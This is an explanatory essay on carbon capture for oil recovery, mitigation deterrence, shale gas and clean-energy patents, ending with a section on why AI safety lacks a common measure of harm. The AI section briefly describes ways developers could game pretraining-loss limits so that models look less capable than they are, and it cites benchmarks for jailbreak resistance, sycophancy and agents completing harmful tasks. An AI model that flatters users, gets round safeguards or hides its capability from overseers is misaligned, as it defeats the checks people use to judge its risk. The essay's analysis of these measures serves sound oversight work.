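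Studies also use different benchmarks. Azzolina et al. (2016) suggest that oil extracted with carbon dioxide captured from a coal plant could have lower emissions per barrel than conventional oil. But producing this oil lowers total emissions only if it replaces enough conventional oil.

*Carbon footprint of oil produced through enhanced oil recovery using carbon dioxide* (Gasós, Pini and colleagues, 2025) tests whether injecting carbon dioxide captured from the air could make oil carbon-neutral, meaning that the field stores as much carbon dioxide as the oil releases. Burning a tonne of oil produces at least three tonnes of carbon dioxide, and oil in a reservoir is at least as dense as the injected gas, so storing the carbon dioxide from burning the oil would take 3 to 4.5 times the space the oil left behind. The excess can fit only if other fluids are removed too. In a field that contains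 only oil and water, more than 70% of the fluid removed has to be water.

Old fields sometimes meet this condition because companies have spent decades replacing their oil with water. When Gasós and colleagues counted only the recovery phase, 5 of 16 real projects stored more carbon dioxide than their oil emitted. When they counted the whole life of the field, assuming that companies had already extracted 35% of the oil, none did, and half emitted 3.7 to 6.6 times as much as they stored.

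Which period to use depends on the decision. If a company is considering whether to inject gas into an old field, the earlier oil has already been burnt, and including it would not help the company decide. For an unopened field, leaving out the earlier oil would be seriously misleading. Gasós and colleagues make much the same distinction. Their test is stricter than the IEA's in another way. It gives no credit for displaced oil, so a project can fail it and still lower world emissions.

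Even within the recovery phase, a study that covers only the first few years makes a project's emissions look too low. All 16 projects began by storing more than they emitted, because the operators filled the reservoir with carbon dioxide before much extra oil came out. A 20-year project typically starts to emit more than it stores after about 10 years.

### Petra Nova and Boundary Dam

Petra Nova, near Houston, captures carbon dioxide from part of the exhaust of one coal unit and sends it to the West Ranch oil field. It opened in January 2017 and was meant to capture 1.4 million tonnes a year. Over its first three years it captured about 3.5 million tonnes, a sixth less than planned. The equipment removed about 92% of the carbon dioxide from the exhaust it treated, but outages reduced the total. A separate gas-fired unit supplied the energy for capture and released its own emissions into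 the air.

The US Department of Energy credited the project with about 4.2 million barrels of extra oil by early 2020. That is more than 800 kilograms of gas per barrel, nearly three times the IEA's figure for ordinary practice and more than the 540 kilograms of emissions that an extra barrel causes. However, these figures come from the project's early phase, when nearly every project looks good by this measure.

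The owners shut the Petra Nova capture plant in May 2020, after the price of oil collapsed, and the coal unit kept running without it. The Japanese company JX Nippon, by then the sole owner, restarted the plant in September 2023. McGlade argues in *Can CO2-EOR really provide carbon-negative oil?* that oil revenue lowers the cost of capture projects and could help the technology become widely used. Petra Nova supports the claim about cost, but it also shows that capture funded by oil revenue can stop when the price of oil falls.

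Boundary Dam, in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, has run for longer. SaskPower, the province's electricity company, rebuilt one coal unit there and began capturing its carbon dioxide in October 2014. The plant was designed to capture about a million tonnes a year but captured only a little over 6 million tonnes in its first ten years, largely because of equipment problems. Most of the gas goes to oil fields, and some goes to Aquistore, a nearby site that stores it without extracting oil. SaskPower was still operating the capture plant in 2025.

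When a coal plant captures less carbon dioxide than planned, the emissions calculated per barrel of oil don't change, because that calculation counts only the gas that reaches the oil field. But the shortfall weakens the case for using capture to keep the plant open, because the uncaptured carbon dioxide goes up the chimney.

### Stratos and oil from air-captured gas

Occidental Petroleum's Stratos plant in West Texas is the largest direct air capture project so far. Hiar (2026), in *World's largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026*, reports that it should capture up to 500,000 tonnes a year, compared with 36,000 for the largest plant now running. Occidental first planned to open Stratos in late 2024, but said in August 2026 that it would open at the end of 2026, so no one has yet measured how much it captures.

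The climate effect will depend on where the carbon dioxide goes. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved wells for storage only for the project in April 2025, but Occidental also uses carbon dioxide on a large scale to extract oil. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that the company has shared plans to use carbon dioxide captured from the air in "unconventional" fields, where oil doesn't flow easily through the rock. BFM Bourse's *Occidental sécurise du CO2 pour doper sa production pétrolière au Texas* reports that Occidental took a further step in late 2026 to secure carbon dioxide for its oil production in Texas.

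If Stratos ran at full capacity and its own emissions cancelled 10% of the benefit, storing the CO2 without producing oil would remove a net 450,000 tonnes a year. If Occidental used all the CO2 to extract oil at the IEA's ordinary rate, it would produce about 1.7 million extra barrels a year. World emissions would then fall by roughly 260,000 tonnes at a displacement share of 84%, and rise by 450,000 tonnes if the oil displaced nothing.

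The use of air-captured CO2 to extract oil has barely begun. *Spiritus Delivers First-Ever Air-Captured CO2 For Enhanced Oil Recovery*, published by Pollution Online on 3 December 2026, carried a company's announcement of the first injection of such CO2 into a producing American oil field. The delivery was just over 2 kilograms, enough to extract about a litre of oil at the IEA's ordinary rate.

### What the 45Q tax credit rewards

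The United States subsidises carbon capture through the 45Q tax credit, named after its section of the tax code. A company earns the credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it captures and then stores or uses. Congress raised the rates in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 and changed them again in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025.

| Source and use of the gas | Credit per tonne under the 2022 law | Credit per tonne under the July 2025 law |
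|---|---|---|
| Smokestack, plain storage | $85 | $85 |
| Smokestack, oil recovery | $60 | $85 |
| Air, plain storage | $180 | $180 |
| Air, oil recovery | $130 | $180 |

These are the full rates, for projects that meet wage and apprenticeship rules. The higher rates for oil recovery apply only to equipment that starts operating after the 2025 law took effect, which would include Stratos.

The credit excludes carbon dioxide from natural deposits, which is one of the distinctions that matter for emissions. It also pays per tonne of carbon dioxide rather than per barrel of oil, which gives operators some reason to inject more gas per barrel. But the payment doesn't depend on what happens to the oil. At 300 kilograms of carbon dioxide per barrel, the 2025 law raised the subsidy for oil recovery from $18 to $25.50 a barrel when the gas comes from smokestacks, and from $39 to $54 when it is captured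 from the air.

Under the 2022 law, a tonne of captured gas used for oil recovery earned about 71% as much as a tonne put in plain storage. By the IEA's figures, each tonne used for oil recovery cuts emissions by 0.63 tonnes, so the old gap in payments roughly matched the difference in climate benefit. At the new rate, the government pays about $135 for each tonne of emissions avoided through oil recovery with smokestack gas, compared with $85 through plain storage (again ignoring the energy used for capture). If the oil displaced no other oil, the government would be paying for an increase in emissions.

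Equal credit rates for oil recovery and plain storage would make sense if oil users paid a carbon tax that covered the harm from burning oil. The tax would account for emissions from the extra oil, so the credit would only need to reward storage. Without such a tax, equal rates encourage companies to choose oil recovery, since they can also sell the oil.

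## Whether carbon capture and cheap gas delay the move away from fossil fuels

A government that expects carbon capture to work later may approve a coal plant now, and the plant will burn coal for decades even if the capture equipment never arrives. Cheap natural gas can also delay the move away from fossil fuels, even when nobody is over-optimistic about technology. Gas cuts emissions where it replaces coal, but it makes research on clean energy less profitable.

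### Mitigation deterrence

Climate researchers use "mitigation" to mean cutting emissions at their source. In 2018, Nils Markusson and colleagues at Lancaster University defined mitigation deterrence as the prospect that introducing, or even considering, another response to climate change will reduce or delay those cuts. The definition is deliberately broad, so even waiting for better clean technology instead of building what already exists could count.

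Their later work is mostly about carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air by planting trees, by direct air capture, or by burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide. AMDEG's *Mitigation deterrence effects of GGRs* (2020), a briefing note from the Lancaster project, compares the problem to eating an extra doughnut after a healthy run.

Capture at fossil plants has a longer history of such promises. According to Green Alliance's *Wishful thinking about carbon removal is slowing down climate action* (2020), new coal plants won approval for years on the condition that they were "carbon capture and storage ready". Suppose a 500-megawatt coal plant runs 70% of the time and emits 950 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If its owner waits ten years and then adds equipment that captures 90% of the emissions, the plant emits about 38 million tonnes over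 40 years. Without the equipment, it emits about 116 million. The condition may not have changed many decisions, though, since some governments would have approved the plants anyway.

Duncan McLaren, another of the Lancaster researchers, distinguished three forms of deterrence in 2020 and estimated how much carbon dioxide each could add to the atmosphere by 2100. The table converts his figures from tonnes of carbon to tonnes of carbon dioxide.

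| Form of deterrence | What happens | Extra carbon dioxide by 2100 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | Planned removal replaces cuts, but nobody delivers it | 180–840 |
| Rebounds | Removal projects cause emissions elsewhere | 90–490 |
| Imagined offsets | People skip cuts because they assume that someone will remove the carbon | 670–1,090 |
| Combined | | 1,360–2,000 |

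Failed carbon removal does this kind of harm only if it has replaced emissions cuts. If a government had planned removal in addition to all its cuts, failure would leave the climate no worse off than if the government had never promised removal.

McLaren illustrates imagined offsets with volunteers who plant trees that will capture 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys credits for the trees might each feel entitled to emit 100 tonnes. If they all did, they would emit 400 tonnes while the trees removed 100.

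The combined range isn't the sum of the lowest and highest figures for each form, because the more removal a plan relies on, the fewer expensive cuts are left for imagined offsets to displace. Even so, the total equals roughly 35 to 55 years of fossil emissions at today's rate. McLaren calculates that it would add 0.6 to 0.9°C of warming if climate sensitivity is near scientists' best estimate.

He presents these figures as a plausible worst case, and they rest on severe assumptions. For substitution and failure, he assumes that 70% of the removal in climate scenarios replaces emissions cuts and that none of it ever happens. For imagined offsets, he takes all the cuts that would cost more than $100 a tonne, subtracts the emissions that a 1.5°C target still allows and the removal already planned, and treats the rest as at risk. His estimate for oil recovery appears to assume that the extra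 oil displaces no other oil. He also leaves out ways removal could help, such as research on air capture that makes capture at cement works cheaper. The figures help show which assumptions matter, but we can't use them to predict how much deterrence to expect.

### Why climate models postpone cuts

A kind of deterrence is easy to find in the models economists use to plan emission cuts. These models calculate the cheapest way to meet a temperature target over a century, and they discount future costs.

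Suppose it costs $150 to avoid a tonne of emissions today and $300 to remove a tonne in 45 years. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the later removal costs about $33 in today's money, so the lowest-cost plan in the model postpones the cut. At 3% the removal costs $79, which is still cheaper than cutting today. At 1% it costs $192, so the lowest-cost plan makes the cut today.

Grant (2021) studied this trade-off in a global model and called it "intertemporal" mitigation deterrence. McLaren's 70% comes partly from earlier studies that ran the same model with and without removal, though other scenarios he examined gave 35% and 84%.

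Postponing emissions cuts isn't a mistake if the planned carbon removal happens, but if it doesn't, a planner can't go back and make the missed cuts. McLaren cites an estimate by Keywan Riahi and colleagues that scenarios designed for 1.9°C of warming would reach 2.5°C without the removal they rely on. A planner who allowed for the chance that removal fails would cut emissions more now.

The models simulate a cost-minimising planner rather than real governments. McLaren argues that modelled scenarios both reflect and influence what policymakers expect. That seems likely, but governments had plenty of reasons to delay expensive emissions cuts before carbon removal appeared in any scenario.

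### Experiments on public support

In *The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal*, Campbell-Arvai, Hart and colleagues (2017) gave 984 American adults information about different kinds of carbon dioxide removal. They found that learning about some kinds made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly reduced support for policies to cut emissions.

The information affected support indirectly, by lowering the perceived threat, and people who felt less threatened supported the policies less. Overall support could still hold steady if the information also increased it in another way. For example, hearing that the world needs to remove carbon from the air might make the problem seem more serious.

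The same four researchers later ran two more experiments, one of which also varied whether people read about the effects of climate change. The Ford School's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy support* (2022) reports that the effects on support for climate policy were very small or absent, which weakened the researchers' earlier result.

The largest test measured behaviour rather than opinions. For *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner placed Facebook advertisements for a large American environmental group. About 340,000 users saw them in three experiments, two of which included messages about carbon removal. The table shows the share of users who signed up for the group's newsletter in one experiment with about 91,000 users, some of whom saw messages about reflecting sunlight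 instead of carbon removal.

| Message in the advertisement | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| We need to cut emissions | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Removal doesn't address the root cause, so focus on cuts | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Removal helps without the need for cuts, so explore it | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |

Despite the paper's title, these differences are not small. Mentioning removal lowered sign-ups by 36% to 43% among liberals and by more than half among moderates. Only the fall among conservatives could easily be due to chance. When the advertisements asked for a "like" instead of an email address, moderates responded about equally to all three messages, while conservatives gave fewer likes when the message mentioned removal.

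The missing sign-ups are hard to interpret. The third message was an appeal to support work on removal, so an environmentalist who wanted emission cuts might have ignored it for that reason. The second was a warning not to be distracted by removal, which is more complicated than a call for cuts. Merk and Wagner expected deterrence to produce more sign-ups for the third message, because people tempted by an alternative to cuts would find it attractive. The experiment shows that talking about removal is a poor way to recruit newsletter readers, but we can't conclude from it that those readers now want fewer cuts.

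Some results point the opposite way. In an earlier experiment by Merk and others, with about 650 people, learning about a plan to reflect sunlight away from the Earth led people to spend more of their own money on carbon offsets, perhaps because the plan frightened them. Tree planting is unlikely to frighten people, so this result may not apply to carbon removal.

In a survey of 2,891 Americans for *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, Sloot and Bostrom (2024) found that people who worried more about climate change were more likely to support direct air capture, and also more likely to expect it to prolong the use of fossil fuels. Apparently, people can support the technology while recognizing this risk.

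Critics of the deterrence argument can fairly conclude that any effect on the public is small, hard to identify and sometimes reversed. But the Lancaster researchers worry mainly about governments and companies, which have more to gain from delay than ordinary people do. Merk and Wagner similarly suggest that the effect may depend more on vested interests and on what politicians believe the public thinks, a possibility that surveys of the public can't rule out.

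Company decisions would be better evidence, such as whether owners cut emissions another way when a capture project fails. The coal unit at Petra Nova kept running without capture after 2020, but one plant can't show what would have happened if nobody had built the capture equipment.

### Separate targets for cuts and removal

In 2019 McLaren, Markusson and colleagues proposed that governments set separate targets for emission cuts and carbon removal. A single target for emissions minus removal, such as "net zero", lets a country make up for weak cuts by promising more removal.

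Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and plans to reach net zero by cutting 60 million and removing 40 million. If it manages only a quarter of the planned removal, its net emissions are 30 million tonnes. With separate targets of 90 million for cuts and 10 million for removal, the same proportional shortfall leaves 7.5 million.

Separate targets cost more if removal turns out to be cheap. If the additional 30 million tonnes of cuts cost $400 a tonne and removal would have cost $200, the country pays an extra $6 billion a year. That extra cost is like an insurance premium, and whether it is worth paying depends on how likely removal is to fail. Given how far capture plants have fallen short of their plans, a fairly high premium seems reasonable.

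The proposal is compatible with supporting carbon removal. Markusson and McLaren write that there is little or no hope of avoiding harmful climate change without a lot of it. They want governments to develop it without using it as a reason to delay cutting emissions.

Someone still has to decide which emissions are too hard to cut. Owners of old steelworks have an obvious reason to say theirs are, and McLaren warns that the promise of carbon removal could make such claims more convincing. Separate targets would at least make a government state how much it is leaving to removal, so that voters and rivals can object.

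### How cheap gas can discourage clean research

American shale gas production rose more than twelvefold between 2007 and 2018, after companies learned to drill sideways through the rock and crack it with high-pressure fluid. Gas soon overtook coal as the main fuel for American electricity. Gas emits less than half as much carbon dioxide as coal per unit of power, so many people called it a bridge to renewable energy.

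In *Climate Change, Directed Innovation, and Energy Transition*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2024) ask how cheap gas affected research. They extend the model of clean and dirty inputs to three sources of electricity: coal, gas and clean power. Coal and gas power each require fuel and a power plant in fixed proportions. Scientists choose whether to improve fossil plants or clean ones. Coal and gas plants share parts such as boilers, so improvements to fossil plants help both.

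The economists model the shale boom as a doubling of productivity in gas extraction. In their data for 2006 to 2010, gas power cost about $78 per megawatt-hour, of which $61.50 was fuel. Halving the fuel cost lowers the total to about $47. Clean power cost $73, so gas goes from slightly more expensive to much cheaper.

In the short run, cheap gas lowers emissions per unit of electricity by 11.5%, mostly because it replaces coal. But it also makes electricity cheaper, so people use 8% more of it and total emissions fall by only about 4.5%. The extra use cancels roughly 60% of the potential reduction in emissions, much as a rebound would.

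The effect on research builds up more slowly. Cheap gas increases sales of gas power and therefore demand for gas plants, which makes it more profitable to improve them. Some scientists leave clean research as a result, and path dependence means more will follow.

The long-run outcome depends on how advanced clean technology was when the boom began. If it was advanced enough, the boom only delays the switch to clean power. If it was far behind, research would have stayed with fossil fuels even without the boom. In the cases between, the boom creates what the economists call a "fossil-fuel trap", in which it permanently prevents a switch to clean technology that would otherwise have happened.

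In the model, the United States falls into the trap under its policies of 2006 to 2020. From about 2023, emissions from electricity are higher than they would have been without the boom, and by 2100 they are 30% to 35% higher. If the clean energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act last permanently, the country escapes the trap, but the boom still holds back clean research for decades.

That second case now looks too favourable. Common Wealth's *New Frontiers of Fossil Capital* (2026), a think tank report, describes how President Biden's climate agenda has unravelled since Donald Trump returned to office. Actual policy probably lies between the economists' two cases.

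The trap is less certain than the delay because it depends on gas and coal extraction continuing to improve fairly quickly. If extraction improves slowly, fossil fuels become relatively expensive and research eventually moves to clean energy, with or without a boom. The model also treats emissions outside the American electricity sector as given, and Acemoglu and colleagues warn against reading its results as forecasts.

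In the model, cheap gas does harm only because the government fails to respond; with the best policy, the gas boom makes people better off. That policy hardly changes the carbon tax, which depends mainly on the damage a tonne of carbon dioxide does, but it raises the subsidy for clean research, already about 70%, by another 25 percentage points in the early decades. Without such a response, the boom is as bad as losing 1.5% of consumption every year, or 0.4% with the Inflation Reduction Act in place permanently. Those losses assume that Americans care about climate damage in other countries. If they care only about damage in the United States, the boom is roughly neutral.

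### What the patents show

Acemoglu and colleagues report that renewable energy's share of American patent applications fell during the gas boom, from 1.9% in 2009 to 0.8% in 2016. They don't count patents for cleaner fossil plants as green, so a decline in that grey research can't explain the fall.

The timing alone doesn't show that gas was responsible. Green patents also fell relative to fossil ones at about the same time in France and Germany, which produce no shale gas, and a similar reversal occurred in China. The economists reply that European inventors sell to the whole world and that gas was becoming more plentiful in Europe too. This is reasonable, but we'd also expect a worldwide decline if inventors everywhere were running out of easy ideas. Cheap Chinese solar panels may also have discouraged some Western inventors, although American wind patents fell just as sharply.

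The economists compared 32 countries from 1978 to 2016 to isolate the effect of gas prices. They found that when a country's gas price was 1% higher, its ratio of green to fossil patents two years later was about 0.25% higher. By this estimate, halving the gas price would lower the ratio by about 16%. The American ratio fell by 31%, from 1.47 in 2006–2010 to 1.02 in 2011–2015, so gas prices might explain about half of the decline. The share could be larger if American prices also influenced inventors abroad, because this comparison largely misses that effect.

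*Does the shale gas revolution hinder clean energy innovation?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with patent data up to 2018. It estimates that the boom lowered the ratio of green to fossil patents by 1.60. This drop is larger than the entire American ratio in the other study, so the two must either count patents differently or make very different assumptions about what would have happened without shale gas. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its direction.

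### Telling a bridge from a detour

The best evidence that gas was a bridge to renewable energy comes from Lindequist and Selent (2025). They compared the United States with a "synthetic" one, a weighted average of other places chosen to resemble it before the shale gas boom. They found that shale gas lowered American greenhouse gas emissions per person by an average of 7.5% a year, even after counting a significant increase in methane. They also found that it sped up the growth of renewable energy between 2007 and 2019. Gas plants can start and stop quickly, which makes it easier to add wind and solar power to a grid.

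This result contradicts the idea that cheap gas immediately crowded out wind and solar farms, but not the claim that it discouraged research into clean technology. Companies can build more wind farms with existing technology while inventors lose interest in the next generation. The study also ends in 2019, four years before the boom starts to raise emissions in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. Up to 2019, gas helped in both studies.

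Most of that help came from replacing coal. Knowledge Problem's *The Coal-to-Gas Switch Was Neither Accident Nor Design*, a 2026 commentary on American states that opened their electricity markets to competition, likewise finds the strongest effect in gas replacing coal and oil. The evidence that these markets also brought in other low-carbon power is weaker, so there is less sign that competition would move the country beyond gas.

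The more emissions gas saves at first, the longer it can delay clean power without raising total emissions. Suppose a country's coal plants emit 1,000 million tonnes a year and clean power would replace them all after 20 years. If gas replaces all the coal now, emissions fall to about 430 million tonnes a year, which saves 11,400 million tonnes over the 20 years. Clean power could then arrive 26 years late without total emissions being higher than they would have been without gas. But if gas lowers emissions by only 4.5%, as in the model, the saving is 900 million tonnes, and a one-year delay cancels it.

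A government that wants to use gas as a bridge to clean energy should ensure that gas replaces coal plants quickly instead of adding to electricity use. It should also keep clean research going in the meantime, because closing a coal plant gives only a one-time cut in emissions.

The rise in European gas prices in 2021 and 2022 offers a good test of the research effect. If the theory is right, green patents should have risen relative to fossil ones from about 2023. Governments also increased support for clean energy during the crisis, so researchers would need to compare countries where prices rose by different amounts. If green patents didn't rise in relative terms, falling gas prices probably weren't the main reason for the earlier decline.

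The simplest check on a new gas plant is what its power replaces. If some of it replaces coal and the rest replaces clean power, the coal share must be at least 43% for emissions to fall, by the model's emission figures. This is getting harder in the United States, because there is less coal left to replace and data centres are adding to demand. A gas plant built to supply a data centre, with no coal plant closing as a result, adds about 430 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, unless the data centre would otherwise have run on coal.

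## Why energy has a common measure of harm and AI research does not

Economists can compare a petrol engine, a grid battery and an oil field because each changes the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. AI researchers have no common unit of this kind, which makes it much harder to tell whether a piece of safety work reduces harm overall.

### What a tonne of carbon dioxide provides

Emissions from different sources add up. If a steelworks emits 3 tonnes and a bus company emits 5, the climate responds to the total of 8. It makes almost no difference where they are, because carbon dioxide lasts long enough to mix throughout the atmosphere. (Soot, by contrast, does much of its damage near its source.)

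Emissions from fuel are easy to calculate. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a government that knows how much petrol people bought knows roughly how much they emitted. This figure already includes the rebound, because people who drive more also buy more petrol.

Governments can also put a price on a tonne of carbon dioxide. They disagree about what the price should be, and official US estimates of the harm from a tonne rose from about $51 in 2021 to about $190 in 2023. But people who disagree about the price can still agree on which of two power plants emits more.

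With a shared unit of harm, researchers can show that a technology's reputation is undeserved, as evaluators did with California's subsidised batteries. They used data on the batteries and the grid's marginal emissions, without having to decide whether batteries are "clean".

### Laboratory figures, leaks and counterfactuals

The emissions figure in a car brochure comes from a laboratory test, and European carmakers improved their test results faster than they reduced emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and 39% more in 2017. The official average fell by about 30% over those years, so new cars' average emissions on the road fell by only about 10%.

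The official emissions test for plug-in hybrids assumed that people would drive them mostly on electricity. New European cars now carry fuel meters, which showed how far off the official figures were. In 2024 the European Commission reported that plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figure, compared with about 1.2 times for ordinary petrol and diesel cars.

The harm from natural gas is harder to measure because some of the gas leaks before anyone burns it. Gas is mostly methane, and a tonne of methane warms the planet about 30 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century, or about 80 times as much over 20 years. If a gas plant emits 430 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and a coal plant emits 950, a leak of about 10% of the gas cancels the gas plant's advantage over a century. Over 20 years, a leak of about 4% is enough (ignoring methane from coal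 mines). In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues estimated that the American oil and gas industry lost 2.3% of the gas it produced, about 60% more than the official inventory showed.

No meter can measure what would have happened otherwise, so researchers can disagree widely about, for example, how much other oil a new barrel displaces or which power plants a battery replaces. But because they are all estimating the same quantity, better data can bring their answers closer together.

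### Training compute and pretraining loss

AI's closest equivalent to fuel is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies can log it and add it up, and some laws use it as a threshold. California's SB 53, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A litre of petrol always releases about the same amount of carbon dioxide, but developers keep getting more capability out of each computing operation. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the AI company Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June because a threshold of 10^26 can miss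 capable models. A lower threshold helps only for a while. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over three years.

Training compute also doesn't depend on how people use the model, or on whether a hundred engineers or a hundred million people use it.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss and use the results in shared safety standards, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen, after the first stage of training. It falls when training methods improve as well as when companies use more compute, so it can reveal progress that a count of operations would miss. Cotra and Denain (2026),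 in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025.

However, OpenAI measured its loss on its own computer code, so other companies can't compare their models with its figures. Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability.

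A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to build models whose loss makes them look less capable than they are. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. They expect auditors to catch a trick this crude but worry about subtler ones. Carmakers did something similar with emissions tests, but a fuel meter can expose a misleading test result, and AI has no check that simple.

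### Capability indices

An index that combines many tests covers both stages of training, but its units don't have a fixed size. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with temperature, where one degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 might be a larger or smaller improvement than 22 points elsewhere on the index. Tests also become too easy. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that by early 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what a leading set of tests could measure.

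An index with perfect units would still measure capability rather than harm. Greater capability can reduce harm, as when a medical assistant makes fewer mistakes, or increase it, as when a hacking tool does more damage.

### Safetywashing and its successors

Safety benchmarks are standard tests meant to measure safety directly. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether these benchmarks measure anything that capability tests don't. They combined the results of 12 capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score is meant to indicate a safer model. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

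| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 29% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user wants | −67% |
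| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, get better scores and advertise them as safety progress, which they call "safetywashing". They recommend reporting how closely each new safety benchmark correlates with capability.

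Correlating benchmark scores with capability across models is a useful check on what a benchmark measures, but it can't identify grey research. A training method might make one model more truthful without making it more capable, even though truthfulness and capability rise together across models. Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark measures real harm.

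The models they tested are very old, but later studies point to a wider problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept, such as bias, often ranked the models differently. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because bias can mean several things, but some benchmarks also seem to measure the wrong thing. In one bias test, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. Results on this test correlate more closely with results on reasoning tests than with results on other bias tests.

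*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement among tests for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. In one test, a model has to judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. Another test measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails can score as well as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked safest of 18 models on the second test, but on the first it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless, the lowest share of any model.

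If two figures for a car's emissions differ, at least one is wrong, but two safety scores for an AI system may differ because they correctly measure different things, and researchers have no agreed way to combine them.

### Incident counts and expert estimates

Counting incidents avoids some of these problems, because an incident is actual harm or a near miss. But a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. The count also has to be divided by the number of tasks the company's models have carried out, which outsiders rarely know. Ten incidents in a million tasks is a worse record than twenty in ten million. Incidents also have to be weighted by severity. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a lorry or a cement works, but there is no agreed rate for comparing leaked medical records with fraud or sabotage.

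Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest one way to get from a test score to real exposure. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. One older Claude model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Since the second kind of request is also more common, the method implies about 11 unrefused requests per million messages for self-harm and 69 for hate. (Two other rows in their table don't follow from the inputs beside them, apparently because two numbers are in the wrong place.)

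This improves on a refusal rate, and for common harms it resembles calculating emissions from fuel sales. But it counts the harmful requests a model answers, and the resulting harm can range from none to a death. Of the 210 safety benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 included a principled reason for their levels.

For harms that haven't happened yet, people usually turn to expert estimates. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among forecasters with strong track records was 0.38%, even though the two groups had spent months exchanging arguments. If a research project removed a hundredth of this risk, the experts' figure should fall from 3% to 2.97%, a change far too small to detect in such estimates.

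### Why nobody can meter a rare harm

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and safety work reduces it to 0.5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% without the safety work and 95% with it, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence that the work had helped. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk was below 1%. Even that assumes the risk stays constant, but companies release new models every few months, and each could change it.

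Engineers estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. For a nuclear reactor, they measure how often pumps and valves fail, then work out which combinations of failures would damage the core. Yu and colleagues recommend adapting this approach to AI. It should work best for systems with a limited job and separate safeguards, such as an agent that can pay invoices only after a person approves them. It is less promising for a general-purpose model, because nobody has a complete list of the ways such a model could cause a catastrophe. Copies of the same model may also share a fault, so engineers can't treat their failures as independent.

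Climate scientists can't directly measure the chance of a catastrophe either. Nobody knows exactly how much warming would make an ice sheet collapse. But the risk rises with the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, so a technology that reduces emissions reduces the risk, even if nobody can say by how much. AI has no known quantity that tracks risk in this way. Training a model with less compute might reduce risk, but it might also make the model less reliable when a hospital uses it.

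### What partial measures can sort

Researchers can still use imperfect measures to distinguish some kinds of work. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss would be worth having despite its gaps and loopholes, because it would slow development and companies could improve the standard later. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing and that auditors check how much goes to improving capabilities.

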